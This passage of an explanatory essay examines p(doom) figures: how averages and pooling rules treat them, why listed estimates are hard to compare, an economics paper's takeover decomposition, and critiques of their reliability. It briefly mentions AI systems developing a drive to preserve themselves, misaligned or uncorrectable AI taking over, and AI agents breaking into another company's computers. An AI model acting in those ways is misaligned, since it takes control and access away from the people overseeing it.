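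Defenders of the arithmetic mean can fairly reply that the mismatch came from keeping the weights equal. If one of three theories is true, a discovery that makes doom look more likely is also evidence for the theory of the person who said 90%, because that person had more reason to expect it. Weighting each theory in proportion to how well it predicted the discovery gives the 90% theory more than a third of the weight and brings the answer to 50.4% in both cases.

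None of these rules allows the pooled answer to be more extreme than every individual answer, though sometimes it should be. Suppose a prize is behind one of three doors. Nina has looked behind the first and Omar behind the second, and both found nothing. Each gives the third door a 50% chance, but anyone who knows what both saw can be certain the prize is there. Tammet and colleagues show that when people have the same prior and independent evidence, the correct approach is to multiply their odds and adjust for the shared prior. With a prior of 50%, two estimates of 90% would pool to almost 99%.

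Multiplying two people's odds together would usually be a mistake for p(doom), because it would count much of their evidence twice. Two people who both estimate 90%, for example, have probably read the same books and argued with the same people.

Logarithmic pooling also has a practical problem with Wikipedia's list. Marc Andreessen's estimate of 0% makes the pooled estimate 0% regardless of the other 38, unless one of them is exactly 100%. If the open-ended entries run to 100%, the calculation multiplies zero by infinity and has no answer. An analyst would have to replace Andreessen's 0% with a small number he did not give.

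Which average to use depends on what it is for. The median, reported with its bounds, is the safest description of a list. The arithmetic mean is better for a decision that rests on several rival theories, because one very low estimate can't cancel out much higher ones. The geometric mean of odds suits forecasters with good records who have answered the same question. If informal estimates answer different questions, no pooling rule can combine them into a meaningful estimate of the risk.

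### How an average moves when nobody changes their mind

Comparing old and new versions of a list may look to journalists like an easy way to find out whether experts are becoming more worried. The table shows the results of applying the same method to Wikipedia's table as it stood in August 2025, March 2026 and December 2026.

| Version | People | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 33 | 35.6–48.0% | 10–50% |
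| March 2026 | 30 | 32.9–49.1% | 10–50% |
| December 2026 | 39 | 29.6–47.8% | 10–50% |

The March row leaves out Roko Mijic, who had joked that his p(doom) was negative. Wikipedia listed him at −60% to −50%, and including him would have lowered both bounds on the mean by about three points.

Both bounds fell between March and December, even though this period included the alarm that followed Coxon's resignation. None of the 30 people's figures changed because of a new statement. Editors recoded the estimates of Bengio, Karnofsky and Musk, which reduced the lower bound from 32.9% to 30.6% and left the upper bound unchanged. They then added nine people, whose mean was between 26.2% and 43.4%, and this lowered both bounds slightly.

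Removing people from the list also changes the average. In August 2025, the list included the computer scientist Richard Sutton at 0%. According to a footnote, he rejected the possibility of an existential catastrophe from AI because he didn't consider human extinction necessarily bad, so his 0% was a value judgment rather than a forecast that people would survive. His row was gone by March, which raised the average of the remaining estimates.

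Over the 16 months, only two figures changed because a person had made a new statement. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, went from 10% to 12%, and the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz went from 60% to 70%. Both changes were on the list by March, when together they raised the mean by only 0.4 points.

Old entries can also hide changes in people's estimates. Of the 39 entries on the list in December 2026, only five were from that year, and eight were from 2023 or earlier, counting Legg's as 2011. If all eight people had since doubled their estimates in private, the list would look the same.

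### Following one person

A better way to detect changes of mind is to ask the same people the same question repeatedly. Dan Hendrycks's report that his estimate rose from about 20% to over 80% in the two years to 2023 is a rough version of this. His odds rose from about 1:4 to more than 4:1, at least a sixteenfold increase. He gave both figures together, so he probably meant the same thing by "doom" each time. But he gave the 20% from memory, and people often misremember their old opinions.

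Liam Robins (2025) put his P(doom) at 2.76% on June 12, 2025, in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*. He had raised it to 3.38% by June 23, and in August 2026 he gave 17.42%. He published his working, which makes the change much easier to analyze.

His independent impression, which he calls his inside view, rose much less, from 37.5% to 42.2%. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* lists the changes behind the new figure. For example, he now gives a 5% chance that artificial general intelligence isn't coming soon, down from 15%, and a 15% chance that intelligence brings moral goodness, down from 30%. He became more optimistic that people could stop a misaligned system in time, raising his estimate from 20% to 30%.

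In 2025, Robins had cut his inside view to 3.38% with a series of discounts. In 2026, he dropped most of them and took a weighted average instead, giving 60% of the weight to superforecasters, whose median was 0.88%, and 40% to himself:

0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% ≈ 17.4%

If he had used this rule in 2025, his estimate would have been about 15.5% instead of 3.38%. So roughly 12 of the 14 percentage points came from the new rule and two from what he had learned about AI.

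He acknowledged that the 60% was largely arbitrary and that he could have adjusted logarithmically. Applying the same weights to the log odds would have given about 4.9%. The choice between two reasonable pooling rules therefore affected his estimate far more than a year of news about AI did.

The superforecasters were also answering a somewhat different question. Their 0.88% was the chance that AI causes the death of at least 10% of humanity by 2050, which includes disasters far short of extinction but excludes a takeover that most people survive. This hardly affects the result under Robins's rule, which would have been 16.9% even if they had said 0%, but it matters a lot under logarithmic pooling, where using their 2.4% estimate for 2100 would have raised the result from 4.9% to 8.7%.

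### A test for comparing two estimates

Two estimates can be compared directly if they match, or nearly match, on outcome, AI's causal role, time horizon, condition, kind of belief and date. Otherwise, a conversion is acceptable if it uses only logic or numbers that the speakers themselves gave. If it would require guessing what one of them believes, the estimates can't be compared.

Superforecasters gave a median estimate of 0.38% for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and AI experts gave 3%, about eight times as high. These estimates can be compared directly because both groups forecast the same outcome in the same tournament, under the same rules. PauseAI notes that domain experts in this study also put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 12%. Comparing that figure with the superforecasters' 0.38% would make the gap about thirtyfold, roughly four times as large, because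 the two estimates are for different outcomes.

Within two days of each other in September 2026, Hubinger put the probability of human extinction in the next ten years at over 10%, and 15 put the probability of human extinction by 2100 at under 1%. Extinction by 2036 is also extinction by 2100, so Hubinger's probability for 2100 must be over 10% as well. The two therefore disagree by a factor of more than ten, however the risk is spread over the century. If the figures were swapped, we couldn't infer a disagreement, because one person could consistently give under 1% for the next decade and over 10% by 2100.

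Krakovna and Christiano both give 20%, but Krakovna's figure is the chance that she herself dies from AI before 2100, and Christiano's is the chance that most humans die within ten years of someone building powerful AI. To convert his figure into hers, we would need his probability that such AI arrives before 2100, how likely he thinks any one person is to be among the dead, and the chance that she dies of something else first. Either could be much more worried than the other, so these estimates can't be compared.

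### Estimates from a list in an economics paper

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much risk of doom a planner who cares about human welfare would accept in exchange for much faster economic growth. They break p(doom) into four probabilities:

- p₁: transformative AI, which can do every economically valuable task better than humans, arrives within some period
- p₂: if it arrives, it takes over the most important decisions
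- p₃: if it takes over, its goals are misaligned with human flourishing from the start
- p₄: if its goals are good at first, it is not corrigible, meaning that nobody can correct those goals when circumstances change

Doom can then happen in two ways, through bad goals at the start or good goals that later go wrong:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

To illustrate the formula, they take nine estimates from PauseAI's list and choose values for the four probabilities that roughly reproduce each one. Three of the nine appear below.

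| Scenario | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | Result | Estimate on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radically Agnostic | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 19% | Yoshua Bengio, 20% |
| Machines of Loving Grace | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 20% | Dario Amodei, 10–25% |
| Nothing Ever Changes | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.38% | superforecasters, 0.38% |

Growiec and Prettner warn that the four probabilities are their own illustrations and shouldn't be attributed to the people named. The warning is needed because many different sets of four numbers give the same total p(doom). For example, the scenarios matched to Bengio and Amodei have almost the same p(doom) but very different consequences for the economy. In the first, there is an even chance that transformative AI doesn't arrive in time. In the second, it certainly arrives but probably doesn't take over.

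The matching also treats the listed figures as answers to the same question. The formula counts only doom that comes through an AI takeover, so it excludes catastrophes caused by terrorists misusing an obedient AI system, which some people on the list may have included in their estimates. The paper uses 50% for Hinton, while Wikipedia's table lists 10–20% or over 50%.

These problems don't affect the paper's calculations of how much risk the planner would tolerate, because those calculations don't use the figures from PauseAI's list. They depend on the growth rate, on how much the planner discounts the future, and on risk aversion, which here determines how quickly extra wealth loses its value. With 30% annual growth after a takeover, a 3% discount rate and a risk aversion of 1.5, the planner accepts at most a 0.28% chance of immediate misalignment. (The paper's text prints this as 0.0028%,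 but its table gives 0.0028 as a probability, which is 0.28%.) With a risk aversion of 1, the limit is 45%, and with 2, it is about 0.001%.

The planner's 0.28% limit isn't directly comparable with the listed estimates, because it assumes that AI has taken over and most of them don't. Comparing them directly would suggest that everyone except Yann LeCun, at under 0.01%, thinks the risk is too high. In the scenario matched to the superforecasters, the chance of doom after a takeover is 19%, fifty times their overall figure. Even LeCun's scenario has a 1% chance of misalignment after a takeover, more than three times the limit. Growiec and Prettner chose that 1% themselves rather than taking it from LeCun, and they report that, as far as they know, nobody has asked experts for these four probabilities.

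## Whether the number measures anything

Coding and pooling can establish what people said about the risk, but not whether any of them know how large it is. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in September 2026 that Hinton's figure rests on neither science nor research, and that it isn't scientific just because a scientist gave it, according to *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng). Other critics object that a percentage makes a guess sound authoritative, that people pick figures to show which side they are on, and that the figures reflect people's training more than any analysis.

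### A forecast that nobody can score

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue from three premises that nobody can show that a p(doom) is reliable.

1. A forecaster who has no data or theory to point to can only ask for trust on the strength of a track record.
2. A track record is relevant only if the earlier questions resemble the new one.
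3. No forecaster has a record on anything like human extinction caused by AI, and if it happens, nobody will be left to score the forecast.

If these claims are right, nobody can show that a p(doom) is well calibrated. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 10% likely happen about one time in ten. Some figures may still be closer to the truth than others, but we can't use past performance to tell which.

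Scoring would also favor optimists. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose Ines gives a 10% chance of human extinction by 2036 and Jonas gives 1%. If people are still around in 2036, Ines scores 0.01 and Jonas 0.0001, and someone who had said 0% would beat them both. Extinction would leave no one to score the forecasts, so the lowest estimate would win whenever they were scored.

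Humanity's survival to 2036 would hardly settle the argument between Ines and Jonas, because both expected it. A reader who trusted them equally beforehand should then trust Jonas only slightly more, by about 52 to 48.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that a forecaster can have a good track record and still habitually exaggerate rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything they forecast, but one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would put a one-in-a-million risk at 1%, which is ten thousand times too high. It would take around a hundred million forecasts to be fairly sure of detecting the difference with one common scoring rule, and around a trillion with the Brier score.

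Those numbers are so large partly because the two imaginary forecasters answer different questions, few of which concern rare events. A tester could use far fewer forecasts by collecting only events that the cautious forecaster calls 1% likely. If 1% is right, the chance that none of 300 independent events happens is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a few hundred such forecasts would reveal the habit. A tester can't collect 300 cases of possible extinction, but 300 possible smaller AI disasters are easier to find.

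AIRO, the project in which AI systems forecast disasters, takes roughly this approach. Its questions range from losses of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of a tenth of the world's population. Harford thinks we might learn something about the larger losses from the smaller ones, which people can at least observe.

### The results so far

The 2022 persuasion tournament provides the best test yet of whether accurate forecasters give high or low estimates of extinction. The answers to 38 of its 172 questions are now known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both superforecasters and experts underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the outcomes that occurred.

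| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four rows largely reflect the same surprise, that language models improved faster than people expected, so they are closer to one miss than four. They don't establish that the superforecasters were also too low on extinction, where they again gave lower estimates, because a person can be wrong about how fast AI improves and still be right about whether it will kill everyone.

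The superforecasters' disadvantage also disappears when all 38 questions are included, among them those on energy, climate technology and weapons. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public. But the typical participant did no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue.

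The institute then compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of the long-run risks and found that the correlations were all close to zero. On this evidence, better forecasters are neither more nor less worried about extinction, so neither side can claim that the most accurate forecasters agree with it.

Forecasting skill may still matter despite that result. When people's scores are so close together, much of the difference between them is luck, which pulls a correlation toward zero. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends getting evidence sooner by holding frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with separate records for machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. It is still unknown whether a good record over two years would carry over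 to questions about 2100.

### Errors that show up without waiting

Some bad estimates can be caught by checking a person's beliefs against each other. A person who puts extinction at 10% by 2036 and 5% by 2100 must be wrong about at least one of them. The same is true of a person who gives superintelligence a 20% chance of ever existing, thinks AI is harmless without it, and has a p(doom) of 30%.

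Interviewers could catch many inconsistent estimates with two or three follow-up questions. But someone can answer consistently whether their estimate is 0% or 99%, so these checks don't show which of the remaining figures are close to the truth.

### Deciding without a good estimate

In a 2023 essay on p(doom), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus points out that a risk doesn't go away just because we can't estimate it. Even without writing down a number, a minister who leaves AI companies alone is acting as if the risk is small enough to accept, and one who shuts them down is acting as if it isn't.

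Marcus quotes Aryeh Englander, a doctoral student working on estimates of AI catastrophe, who recommends first working out how high the risk would have to be to change a decision, then checking whether the plausible estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. For example, a government might think mandatory safety tests are justified if the risk is above 0.1%, and a halt to AI development only if it is above 5%. If its advisers' estimates run from 1% to 50%, all of them are high enough to justify the tests, so the government should require them and the advisers can stop arguing about that. But the estimates fall on both sides of 5%, so the advisers still have to argue about the halt, and no existing method will settle it.

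Narayanan and Kapoor reply that governments have to justify burdensome restrictions to the people who bear the burden, and that a forecaster's unexplained judgment doesn't justify them. They prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and they claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. A reader commented that uncertainty applies to their argument too. If the forecasts are as unreliable as they say, it is hard to see how they can be confident that restrictions would increase the risk, and a sensible policy should also work if the risk turns out to be high.

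Ignorance is not a reason to favor low estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor's stronger argument is political. They argue that anyone who wants to restrict other people's freedom should bear the burden of proof. A person can accept that principle and still have a p(doom) of 20%.

### A hunch with a percent sign

The critics of September and October 2026 worried mostly about how a percentage affects its audience. Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and thinks a famous researcher's figure is backed only by the researcher's reputation. Gold worries that the public will take such figures for expert estimates, and points out that Hubinger graduated from college in 2019. Wright, writing for Gizmodo, thinks that presenting hunches as statistics confuses an already anxious public.

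Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that Hinton has called P(doom) estimates "all just gut feelings". He told the BBC in September that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

He told Huang that he isn't trying to predict anything. He wants people to understand that something extremely serious could really happen, and says you wouldn't get into a car if someone told you it had a 10% chance of overturning. Gold is right that caveats like his tend to get lost. The headline of 凤凰网's report on the interview gives the probability of extinction as 10–20% without mentioning that he said he wasn't making a prediction.

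Hinton's car comparison requires the risk to be large, though not exactly 10%. Few people would get into a car with a 10% chance of overturning, or even a 1% chance. But people accept tiny risks every time they drive, so the warning would be misleading if the real figure were one in a million.

Harford also worries that even an accurate number can leave people unprepared. He retells a story about a big maker of mainframe computers whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. They didn't think about what kind of machine would supply it, so even a perfect forecast wouldn't have prepared them for laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government that knew p(doom) was exactly 8% wouldn't know whether to prepare for an engineered virus or a slow loss of influence.

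Gold wants researchers to keep warning people without giving a number. But "a serious risk" could mean 1% to one listener and 50% to another. Sherman Kent found the same problem with "a serious possibility" in 1951. Dropping the percentage also wouldn't remove the borrowed authority. Coxon's post, which contained no probability, spread further than Hubinger's.

Numbers also let people check whether someone responds sensibly to news, a use that Gold accepts. Suppose that in June 2026 Rosa had a p(doom) of 2%. She thought AI agents were five times as likely to break into another company's computers that summer if the world was heading for catastrophe as they were if it wasn't. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Rosa's odds should go from 1:49 to 5:49, which makes her new p(doom) about 9%. If she still says 2%, a friend can ask her why, but the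 friend would have no estimate to check if she had only ever said that doom was "possible".

A speaker can keep these benefits and avoid some of the false authority by stating how much confidence the number deserves. The IPCC does this for climate research, using separate terms for how likely something is and how good the evidence is. "About 10%, with very low confidence" is closer to what Hinton believes than "10%", though it is less quotable.

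Shendruk also rejects averages, arguing that combining baseless numbers produces "a single baseless number". The tournament results partly contradict this, since the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's. But averaging cancels only errors that differ from person to person, and leaves those that everyone shares.

### Belief or badge

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that a high p(doom) has become a way for people in AI safety to show commitment to the cause. If some groups reward high figures, a person's estimate may depend more on their friends than on what they expect to happen. Low figures could work the same way among investors. Harford observes more generally that people make predictions to start conversations, get attention or build a reputation. He retells the story of an astrologer whom Louis XI of France planned to execute. When asked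 to predict his own death, the astrologer said that he would die three days before the king, and the king spared him.

Signals and beliefs predict different behavior, so researchers could tell them apart.

| Test | If the figure is a belief | If the figure is a badge |
|---|---|---|
| Ask half the group anonymously and half in front of colleagues, chosen at random | Both halves give similar figures | The public half gives figures closer to the group's norm |
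| Important news arrives | People move in the direction they said they would | People stay near the group's norm |
| Look at private choices, such as pension savings | Choices fit the figure | Choices ignore the figure |

Public sacrifices are less useful than they seem for telling whether a stated P(doom) is a sincere belief or a show of group loyalty. A researcher who gives up a fortune to warn the world probably means it, but an expensive gesture is also the most convincing way to show loyalty. Moving toward a respected colleague's estimate is ambiguous too, because taking other people's opinions into account can make an estimate more accurate.

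Some evidence limits how much signaling can explain. AI Impacts doesn't publish respondents' names with their answers, so a researcher gains no standing by answering 10%. Still, 47% of those who saw the broad version in 2023 answered 10% or more. In the persuasion tournament, few participants changed their minds, even though the organizers paid people for being persuasive. That fits the badge theory, but it also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's own view that there is little evidence on this subject that could change anyone's mind.

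### Field's survey of experts

Experts have not converged on a p(doom), although they might be expected to if their estimates came from careful analysis of the same evidence. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examined whether what they had read could explain the disagreement. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and got 111 responses. He also contacted about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of his LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey.

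Field asked respondents how familiar they were with four machine-learning terms and four AI safety terms, then how strongly they agreed with nine statements. Despite the paper's title, he didn't report asking anyone for a p(doom). Respondents then read one of four passages, assigned at random, and rated the statements again. Three passages warned about the dangers of technology, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk.

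Respondents fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a tool that people can control, and tended to agree that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Others saw it as an agent that might develop a drive to preserve itself. Respondents who knew AI safety terms leaned toward the second view. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

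Field suggests that skepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. His data support this only modestly. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. The correlation between knowing that term and thinking catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers.

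A few safety researchers could account for much of even that. They know the terms and are very worried, and most came from a single fellowship. There were probably only seven of them, since the averages Field reports for the group are all multiples of one seventh (1.57 is 11/7 rounded, for example).

The abstract also understates how familiar experts were with instrumental convergence. It states that only 21% had heard of the concept, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. About 16% more knew a little about it, and some of the remaining 63% had heard of it.

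Even a strong correlation between familiarity with AI safety and worry wouldn't show who is right. Reading about AI safety may worry people because the arguments are good, or people who are already worried may be more likely to read about it. Believers in astrology know more astrological terms than astronomers do, but that isn't evidence for astrology. A skeptic could even use Field's numbers to argue the opposite, because the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with machine learning.

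Only the random assignment of passages allowed the survey to test cause and effect, and the passages produced no clear change in anyone's views. This is weak evidence against the idea that skeptics just need to hear the arguments. But the passages took less than five minutes to read, only 87 people continued past them, and reading a short extract is very different from knowing a field.

The general objection that p(doom) reflects a person's background doesn't by itself show that the estimate is wrong. Medical training makes people believe in germs, for example, and that belief is true. It matters whether the training gave people evidence or just habits of thought, and Field's questions couldn't separate the two.

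His results also show that we can infer little about a person's probability estimate from a statement of concern. Of his respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least 20% must therefore have agreed with both. The two answers are compatible, since a person can take a 1% risk seriously and think that an estimate of 50% overstates it.

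### Why the estimates are so far apart

*Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, cites a survey that asked AI experts for the chance of human extinction within five years. Their answers ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10, a ten-billion-fold difference. The eight reasons include groupthink, ordinary biases and the anchoring effect of asking for percentages or odds. The other reasons have more to do with the question itself.

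One reason to doubt that P(doom) measures anything is that people can guess with very little information, and the question puts almost no limit on how wrong they can be. Someone who doesn't know the population of Tanzania still knows that it is more than ten thousand and less than a few billion. People have no similar knowledge to narrow down the probability of extinction, which could be one in ten or one in a trillion.

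Data on smaller disasters give limited help in estimating the risk of extinction. Researchers have compiled records of over 13,000 terrorist attacks and found a regular relationship between the number of deaths and how often attacks that deadly occur. Extending this trend to the whole human population, titotal gets a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction from a terrorist attack within 50 years. But the attacks in the data differ in size by a factor of about a thousand, and the extrapolation covers another factor of ten million. If the trend line bends down only slightly over that range, the estimate falls by a factor of a thousand or more. AIRO would have the same problem, because its smaller disasters would have to support a similar extrapolation.

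Another reason is misplaced humility. titotal imagines asking a friend, Ed, for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. Ed knows nothing about volcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that it won't, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so Ed's answer is about 700 times too high.

Hinton has said something similar. In the BBC interview, he called it silly to put the risk at only 1% and added that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to an earlier 凤凰网 article, *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026). If nobody knows, it isn't obvious why 1% should be sillier than 10%. Ignorance alone can't set a minimum, so his objection to 1% has to rest on a reason that Ed lacks. Hinton expects AI to become smarter than people soon, and nothing like that has happened before.

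Calculating p(doom) by multiplying the probabilities of a series of steps can make the estimate too low, and small errors at each step can compound into a large one. In 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He divided the race into six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, and 0.5⁶ is about 1.6%. But a candidate strong enough to survive the early stages is more likely to survive the later ones. With an 80% chance at each stage, the answer would have been 26%.

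titotal concludes that the estimates are too uncertain to be informative. That is a fair verdict on the exact figures, but several of these errors have a known direction. Ed's humility pushes estimates up and Silver's arithmetic pushes them down, so a reader who can see how someone reached a number can sometimes tell which way to correct it.

### Better methods cost more

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 66 sources on threats to humanity such as pandemics, asteroids and AI. Nearly half, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on somebody's opinion without a specific model or data behind it. Beard, Rowe and Fox also rated ten methods, four of which appear below.

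| Method | Rigor | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's judgment | low to medium | very low | high | low |
| Averaged survey of experts | medium | low | medium | low |
| Structured discussion among experts | medium to high | medium | low | medium |
| Bayesian network | medium to high | high | low | medium |

An informal p(doom) belongs in the first row and AI Impacts' surveys in the second. In a structured discussion, such as the Delphi technique, experts give estimates and reasons, read an anonymous summary of everyone else's, and then revise their own. A Bayesian network maps how a disaster could come about, with a probability for each link. It can handle dependence between steps, which was the problem in Silver's calculation.

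A formal model doesn't guarantee agreement. Two research teams used the same simple model to estimate the chance that a laboratory accident would start an influenza pandemic, and their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. Beard and colleagues also doubt that anyone can give extra weight to the best forecasters of extinction, because there is no obvious way to tell how success on short-term questions relates to success on long-term ones. They note that superforecasters do noticeably worse on questions about events more than a year ahead.

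They called for structured discussion about AI in particular. The persuasion tournament came fairly close to that two years later. Participants argued for months and wrote down their reasons, and the two sides still ended up far apart, but other people can now examine their reasoning.

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute replied in GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* that the methods rated highest for quality were also the hardest to use. Baum doubts that every risk needs a number, because an action that reduces a risk and has no downside is worth taking however large the risk is, and because decision-makers often learn more from the analysis than from the final probability. In *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020), Beard and colleagues accepted that quality trades off against ease of use but thought the field could easily improve on both. Asking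 podcast guests to explain their figures would be an easy first step.

### Concern, rank and risk

A p(doom) can be a reasonable measure of how worried a person is about AI. Someone who says 60% is almost certainly more worried than someone who says 0.1%. In Field's survey, people who took the risk more seriously also tended to want artificial general intelligence later or never, as one would expect if their concern was sincere.

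P(doom) is a coarse measure. Marcus recounts that Katja Grace, the founder of AI Impacts, arrived at 19% in a talk, then told the audience not to take the number too seriously because she might change it the next day. A difference between 15% and 20% may therefore mean nothing. People can also interpret the same figure differently. Lina Khan considered herself an optimist at 15%, while Narayanan and Kapoor would use that label only for people at roughly a thousandth of that figure.

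Figures can also rank people by how worried they are, provided that they answered the same question in the same format. If asking for percentages pushes everybody's answer up, the most worried person will usually still give the highest figure. Rankings are therefore more reliable than the figures themselves, but someone who answers 20% isn't necessarily twice as worried as someone who answers 10%.

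Hinton's record suggests that his figure reflects his level of alarm more closely than a calculation. 凤凰网 reports that he used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now thinks it may be ten years or less. His figure has stayed at 10–20% since 2024. If it covers the next three decades, the shorter timeline should have raised it considerably, unless he also became more hopeful about surviving.

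None of this shows that a p(doom) measures the risk. You can test a thermometer by checking that it reads 0°C in ice water and 100°C in boiling water. Researchers can't test p(doom) this way because they have only one world and don't know its risk. They would need several worlds with known risks, so they could check whether people in the more dangerous ones gave higher figures.
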